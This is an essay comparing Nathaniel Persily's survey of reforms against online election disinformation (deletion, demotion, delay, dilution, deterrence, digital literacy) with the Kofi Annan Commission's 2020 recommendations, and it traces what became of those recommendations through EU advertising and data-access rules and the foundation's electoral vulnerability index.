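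Elections are a particularly hard test for this system because raters from both sides are least likely to agree on the claims that most divide the parties. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026), a review published the day after the vote, found that users had put notes on politicians' posts, but that some of the notes were not fact checks.

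Meta is now testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has urged it to keep professional fact-checking as well (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

### Delay

Delay is the most direct response to velocity and virality. Persily takes his main example from Krishna Bharat, the founder of Google News, who compared a fast-growing story to a tsunami that sensors can detect far from shore. Software would look for fast-spreading stories and check them for eleven warning signs. Forwarding of a suspicious story would pause while people reviewed it, which should take a few hours and always less than a day.

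Suppose that three days before an election, a website called the Lakeside Courier reports that voting machines in one county are switching votes. The topic is politically charged, and shares rise from 200 in the first hour to 9,000 in the third. The site's domain changed hands six weeks ago, it has no record of credible journalism, and its pages are structured like a known fake news site's. Fact-checkers have flagged another site carrying the story, and social media users often cite both sites alongside known fake news sources. The accounts forwarding the story have spread hoaxes before. Several reliable users have flagged the story, and no credible newspaper has picked it up. The platform pauses forwarding, and a reviewer phones the county's election office.

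The pause works well if the story is false. But suppose the Courier is a new local paper with a real scoop. Its story would still show several of the same signs, including a charged topic, rapid growth, a new source and no coverage elsewhere. If it appeared the evening before the vote, even a few hours' pause could keep it from voters until it was too late. Persily suggests that platforms disclose afterwards which stories they paused, to discourage bias, but that would come too late to help the Courier's readers.

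Persily also suggests kinds of delay that don't require anyone to judge a story, such as making it harder to quote other people's posts or giving less weight to users who like or forward everything. Twitter tried something similar around the 2020 American election, when it prompted people to add a comment before retweeting. It reported that overall sharing fell by 20 percent, but nearly half of the additional comments were a single word. WhatsApp reported a 70 percent drop in heavily forwarded messages after it limited them to one chat at a time in 2020. Such delays work even on encrypted services and are harder to abuse politically, but they also slow true stories and corrections.

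### Dilution and diversion

Dilution means adding so much good content that bad content has less effect. Persily thought the Nordic countries were well placed to do this because they fund public news services that are protected from political control and have broad public support. He thought the United States was badly placed, and its position has worsened since Congress withdrew federal funding for public broadcasting in July 2025.

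China uses the same technique for the opposite purpose. Persily cites an estimate that its government posts nearly 450 million social media comments a year, many of them cheerful distractions from anything that might lead people to organise against it.

Diversion steers people towards better material. Facebook's Related Articles did this by placing up to three articles, often by fact-checkers, beside a false story. The added articles also left the false story less room on the screen. *Facebook's Alternative Facts* recounts that Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, used the phrase "alternative facts" when she described this to a Senate committee in 2018.

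Jigsaw, a Google offshoot, took a more ambitious approach with the Redirect Method. It interviewed defectors from the terrorist group ISIS and listed search terms that potential recruits were likely to use. People who searched for those terms saw advertisements leading to videos chosen to make ISIS less attractive. Many of the videos did not openly attack the group. Jigsaw reported that 320,000 people watched them during an eight-week pilot, but that figure does not show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

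Persily finds these methods gentle but thinks they are riskier when used in ordinary politics than against terrorism. He cites research by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson suggesting that biased search results can shift undecided voters. A company that regularly steered people away from one party's claims would have that power even if it only meant to correct errors.

### Deterrence

Deterrence aims to discourage people from spreading harmful content by penalizing them for it. After the 2016 election, the Obama administration imposed sanctions on two Russian intelligence agencies, three companies and four individuals, expelled 35 officials and closed Russian outposts in New York and Maryland. These measures responded to the loss of sovereignty, but they didn't end Russian operations. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT over a scheme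 to put nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that published political videos. We can't tell how much more Russia would have done without the sanctions.

Cutting off money works better against people who only want money. Persily's example is a group of Macedonian teenagers who ran pro-Trump fake news sites in 2016. They had also tried pro-Clinton sites, but Trump stories brought in more traffic and therefore more advertising income. The sites closed when Google and Facebook stopped serving advertisements on them. X has since created a similar incentive by sharing revenue with popular accounts, although it says posts corrected by a community note earn nothing.

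The political scientist Kevin Munger tested a milder penalty in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017). He found a little over 200 white men who had used a racist slur against other people on Twitter, then used accounts he controlled to reply that such language hurts real people. Each account appeared to belong to a white or black man and had either about 500 followers or almost none. Munger then tracked the men's tweets for two months. Only rebukes from the apparently white accounts with about 500 followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur, by about 0.3 tweets a day in the first week.

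Persily calls this research promising, but it has limits as a model for platforms. Among the men who gave personal information on their profiles, a rebuke from a black man with few followers increased the use of slurs. Rebukes also seem to work less well against falsehoods. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), found that Twitter users whom they corrected for posting false political news then shared more low-quality and partisan content. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. Rebukes may work less well against falsehoods because someone who shares a false story may believe it, while a man who tweets a slur usually knows he is breaking a norm.

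### Digital literacy

Digital literacy programmes are aimed at users, who make it possible for content to go viral by forwarding it. The programmes usually teach schoolchildren to check sources and tell news from advertising. Persily describes Stanford materials for high school teachers and a Swedish curriculum that covers how to use digital technology critically.

But he thinks older people may need the training more, because early research found them more likely to consume, believe and spread false stories. In *Less than you think* (2019), Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker found that Facebook users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites during the 2016 campaign as the youngest users did, though more than 90 percent of all users shared none.

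Persily offers two explanations. Older people may have less experience of the internet, or they may have fewer Facebook friends. Someone with hundreds of friends will probably never scroll down to a demoted story, but someone with only a few may reach the end of the feed and see it. If the second explanation is right, teaching is only part of the remedy, because demotion may not keep these users from seeing the story. Labels would help them more, since a label stays on the story however far down they scroll.

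Training can help those who take it. In a study by Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock (2022), older Americans who took an online course on spotting false news went from 64 to 85 percent accuracy in judging headlines, while a comparison group barely improved. But the participants chose to take the course, and the people who most need one may be the least likely to sign up.

Persily also wants people to learn how particular platforms work, including how to report a post and recognise a verified account. This matters most in countries where most people reach the internet mainly through Facebook and the company relies heavily on users to report problems. But such lessons date quickly. American users can no longer send a story to Facebook's professional fact-checkers, and since 2023 a blue tick on X has mainly shown that the owner pays for a subscription.

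## What the commission took from the report in 2020

The commission launched its final report, *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age*, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020. It made 13 recommendations to governments, platforms and the people who run and monitor elections, whereas Persily had only surveyed reforms.

### How the commission worked

The Kofi Annan Commission consulted experts and officials in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and India, and met the European Commission and leading internet companies. It ordered research papers from Latin America, Africa and Asia. The Latin American paper, by Pablo Boczkowski, Eugenia Mitchelstein and Mora Matassi, concluded that social media "amplify prior patterns rather than create new ones". That conclusion became one of the final report's main ideas.

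Stedman supervised the research and led the drafting. He worked with Laura Jakli, a Berkeley doctoral student who ran the research team at Stanford, and Samantha Bradshaw, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute.

Facebook and Twitter helped pay for the work, along with the Austrian chancellery, the Open Society Foundation, the United Nations Foundation and a private donor, William H. Draper III. According to the acknowledgements, this mix of funders encouraged constructive engagement "without compromising the independence of the Commission", but they don't list how much each one gave. The contents offer some support for the claim, since the commission accuses the large platforms of denying evidence that their products abetted violence and of running smear campaigns against critics, and it wants governments to fine them and force them to share data. It is harder to tell whether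 the funding affected what the commission left out.

### How much of it is Persily's

The commission's first endnote cites Persily for the "unique properties" of the new technologies. The commission lists virality, velocity, anonymity, homophily and "transnational reach" but drops monopoly from his list, and none of its 13 recommendations concerns competition. Persily himself had argued that breaking up the companies would leave their power over ranking intact, and the commission does want academics to audit the platforms' algorithms for bias towards extremism. Both points count against attributing the omissions to Facebook's money.

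"Transnational reach" is also narrower than Persily's term "sovereignty", which included the power of American platforms over debate in other countries. The commission treats this concern mainly as a staffing problem in its final report. It notes that moderators in Silicon Valley may not understand the politics or religion of the countries whose posts they judge, and it wants platforms to hire more experts who speak local languages.

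Persily's influence is clearest in the chapter on foreign interference. He had described an industry that sells "the various commodities of election interference", and the commission uses the same phrase. Both describe a Russian model of a nation state "acting to destabilize an adversary". Both also say that foreign operations are increasingly hard to distinguish from campaigning by "official arms of domestic political actors", but the commission does not cite him in any of these passages.

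The other 162 endnotes don't mention the report, but seven cite Persily's other work. Four cite all or part of a book on social media and democracy that he edited with the political scientist Joshua Tucker. Two cite a paper on the security of American election systems that he wrote with his fellow commissioner Alex Stamos and two colleagues. The last cites a statement from the leaders of Social Science One, his data-sharing project.

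Citations are a poor measure of Persily's influence because he was a commissioner. According to Stanford's page for his report, the university's Program on Democracy and the Internet, which he co-directed, ran the commission's work. He may have written the matching passages himself, or the drafters may have reused a paper that the commission already had. But he was far from the only influence. Many of the figures in the disinformation chapter, for example, come from Bradshaw and her Oxford colleagues.

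### What became of the seven reforms

The table matches Persily's seven kinds of reform with the commission's closest recommendations, numbered in brackets. The commission did not use his categories, so some matches are approximate.

| Persily's reform | Closest recommendation |
|---|---|
| Deletion | None of its own |
| Demotion | None of its own |
| Disclosure | Publish who pays for political ads and whom they target (8, 11); label bots (9) |
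| Delay | Have people review posts that spread widely (12); stop digital political ads at least 48 hours before a vote (8) |
| Dilution and diversion | Fund groups that counter hate speech and support national partnerships against disinformation (1) |
| Deterrence | Fine platforms that fail to label bots (9); bar campaign consultants who break the rules (7) |
| Digital literacy | Teach it in schools and through programming for the general public (10) |

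The commission avoided deletion and demotion partly because it saw significant harm in making profit-seeking companies the "arbiters of truth". It thought that NetzDG's 24-hour deadline for clearly unlawful posts encouraged platforms to remove too much, and noted that authoritarian governments had copied the law. It also pointed out that much hate speech now comes from prominent politicians, so a platform that removes it may be interfering in a campaign.

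But other recommendations require the same judgments. Recommendation 13 asks platforms to limit the reach of disinformation, which in practice usually means demoting or deleting it. Under recommendation 11, only candidates and groups that had pledged to avoid deceptive practices could buy political ads, and platforms would use the pledge to decide which ads to accept. Stedman said in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World* that Facebook should refuse an ad that "grotesquely distorts the facts", which would require someone at Facebook to decide which ads do so.

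The commission weakened the proposal for delay. It kept the human check from Krishna Bharat's version but didn't mention the pause in forwarding or Persily's suggestion of disclosure afterwards. It warned that responding once a post has gone viral is too late, yet asked for human review of posts that reach "a certain level of virality". It didn't suggest a threshold. A low one would resolve this conflict, but platforms would need many more reviewers.

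Encryption makes review even harder on WhatsApp. The commission cites research on Brazil's 2018 election that shows why this matters. Junk news made up only 1.2 percent of election content on Twitter, while just four of the 50 most shared images in public WhatsApp groups contained factual information. Yet none of the commission's recommendations deals specifically with encrypted services.

The 48-hour pause on ads partly addresses Persily's worry about last-minute lies. But it applies only to paid messages, so users could still forward a false story, and anyone the story targeted couldn't buy ads to rebut it.

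Persily and the commission differ mostly in emphasis on anonymity. Persily lists it among the dangers but defends its value to dissidents. The commission calls it "essential to democracy and electoral integrity" and would rather label bots than identify people. Unlike California's law, its proposal makes platforms responsible for the labels. The commission makes an exception for people who fund political ads, whom platforms would have to name. In a repressive country, that could expose the dissidents whom the commission wants anonymity to protect.

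### The platform coalition

Recommendation 13 also calls for the platforms to form a coalition against threats to elections, like the ones they already have against terrorism and child exploitation. Persily had seen some value in this kind of cooperation, and thought companies could do more by harmonising their policies on hate speech and disinformation and by sharing lists of known bad actors.

But he had doubts about a full consortium, beyond his concern that American companies would set speech rules for the world. He wondered whether antitrust law would allow it and whether one set of standards could suit both a search engine and a messaging app. He also asked why a company would join when it could let a rival become the "face of fake news". If only two or three companies mattered, he thought it might be better to make policy for them directly.

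The commission doesn't answer these doubts. Its comparison with child exploitation is also weak, because companies looking for that material can largely agree on what it is, while the commission itself observes that most disinformation mixes truth and falsehood in ways that make it hard to define.

In February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a narrower, voluntary accord against deceptive AI-made content in that year's elections. It avoided most of the problems Persily had raised because it covered one kind of content and let each company apply its own rules.

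### Different harms and different countries

Stedman told the Freeman Spogli Institute that most people misunderstood the threat as a general excess of disinformation and a loss of shared facts. The commission was more concerned with "mutual security", an idea it took from the political scientist Robert Dahl. This requires the losers of an election to trust that they will be free to compete in the next one, and the winners to trust that the losers won't turn to violence. If people already hate the other party and distrust the press, false stories and hate speech can persuade them that losing once means losing forever, which makes cheating and violence more tempting.

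Persily had asked what was new about the technology, and the commission went on to consider where it was most dangerous. It concluded that the danger was greatest in the new democracies of the global south, many of which already had a history of electoral violence. Annan had mediated in Kenya after the 2007 election, when more than 1,200 people died in the violence.

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The commission's claim that polarized countries with partisan media are more vulnerable rests mainly on Edda Humprecht's comparison of four Western democracies and a book about American media by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts. The commission itself complains that most research covers the United States and Europe.

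The commission's success stories also call for some caution. Indonesian fact-checkers examined 821 cases of political disinformation around the 2018–19 elections, and a Mexican system identified 217 on election day in 2018. These figures measure the amount of work done, not whether voters believed fewer false stories. The commission calls Nigeria's Abuja Accord of 2015, in which presidential candidates pledged to campaign peacefully, "a clear success". It cites as evidence that candidates renewed the pledge and others copied it, but gives no figures on violence in that election.

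Because it was concerned with whole elections, the commission added much that Persily's report on online speech had left out:

- an index of which elections are most vulnerable to online interference and disinformation (1);
- training for election authorities, and cybersecurity teams that could go to a country on request (1, 2);
- an international convention on which kinds of foreign involvement in elections are legitimate (4);
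- codes of conduct for companies that sell voting equipment and for international campaign consultants (6, 7);
- laws forcing platforms to share data with researchers (9).

The proposals on equipment address problems that social media reform could not fix. Some vendors had paid kickbacks to officials who bought expensive and insecure systems. In Mozambique in 2014, the government held down voter registration in opposition areas by sending inadequate equipment and poorly trained teams.

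### Political advertising since 2020

The commission wanted governments to define political advertising in law, because the companies each defined it differently. It admitted this would be hard. A razor advertisement that refers to sexual harassment is partly political, and a newspaper that pays to promote its reporting on Facebook is technically buying an ad about politics.

The EU tried to define political advertising in a regulation that has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers ads by or for political actors, as well as other ads designed to influence a vote or legislation. Each ad must carry a label and information about who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. This matches the first half of recommendation 8 fairly closely, but the regulation sets no minimum audience size and no 48-hour pause. It restricts targeting to people who have explicitly consented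 to the use of their data for political ads, and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. The Kofi Annan Commission met the European Commission during its consultations, but that doesn't show that it influenced the law.

Google responded by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both complained that the rules were too broad or uncertain to apply. In 2020 the commission had noted that the platforms were asking legislators for direction. It had also praised digital ads for letting poorly financed candidates reach voters cheaply. Those candidates probably lost more from the withdrawal than large parties, which can afford television and posters. Politicians can still post for free, subject to the platforms' ordinary rules.

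### Access to data

In early 2019, Persily was still trying to get platforms' data voluntarily through Social Science One, which he had co-founded the year before, and his report did not propose forcing platforms to share it. Nonprofit foundations paid for the project so that academics didn't have to take Facebook's money. *The Challenges and Opportunities for Social Media Research* explains that before the project, the most influential studies of Facebook data came mainly from the company's own staff or from academics with special arrangements, and Facebook often had to approve their work before publication.

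In a December 2019 statement, which the Social Science Research Council republished, the project's leaders complained that after more than a year and a half Facebook had still not released the full dataset it had promised. They said researchers had received a "light" version of very limited scientific value. The commission cites this statement to support its argument for compulsory access. So Persily probably influenced recommendation 9 through the failure of this project rather than through his report.

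Persily resigned as co-chair in October 2020 after what he called "years of frustration", according to Tech Policy Press' *Stanford Professor Proposes Platform Transparency and Accountability Act*. The following year, Facebook admitted that data it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users. Persily then drafted a law to make sharing compulsory and submitted it with his Senate testimony in October 2021. The Belfer Center's *Congress and Researcher Access to Social Media Data* traces the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to that draft. The bill would have required platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Senators introduced it in 2022 and 2023, but it did not become law in either Congress.

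The EU went further with Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest platforms through a national regulator. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers can also ask platforms directly for data that is already public. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome, and in December it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

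Article 40 lets researchers obtain internal data only for work on risks within the EU, which is a serious gap for the commission's purposes. A study of hate speech in Kenya, for example, would not normally qualify. Voluntary access produced more than Persily's experience suggested it would, since Meta later cooperated on the experiments around the 2020 American election. But outside researchers can't make Meta run the same experiments in another country.

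### The foundation's own follow-up

The Kofi Annan Foundation has carried out some of the recommendations itself, most visibly the vulnerability index. Researchers first built the index in 2022 using machine learning, according to *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025-2026 Technical Report* (Randahl, Leis and Gåsste, 2025). It draws on World Bank indicators, data on the state of democracy in each country, and a dataset on digital politics. It produces annual forecasts up to two years ahead for each country with a scheduled election.

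The index forecasts violence, however, whereas the commission had asked for an index of interference and disinformation. A second version comes closer because, according to the Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025-2026*, it assesses how social media and digital tools may contribute to electoral violence. Even so, an election could be heavily manipulated online and still get a low score if it stayed peaceful. Romania's annulled 2024 vote shows that interference can ruin an election without violence.

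The Kofi Annan Foundation has since released an index for 2026–2027 and added analyses of individual countries. In the foundation's *Beyond the Index*, Anu Juvonen of the European Partnership for Democracy points out that groups working to prevent election violence have to set priorities when funders are cutting back. An index can help them do that even if it can't predict a particular disinformation campaign.

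Before Kenya's 2022 election, the Kofi Annan Foundation also urged candidates to sign a pledge with six commitments about their conduct online, including one to avoid all forms of gender-based violence, according to its *Elections & Democracy in the Digital Age*. The pledge was milder than the commission's proposal, because a candidate who refused to sign could still buy ads.
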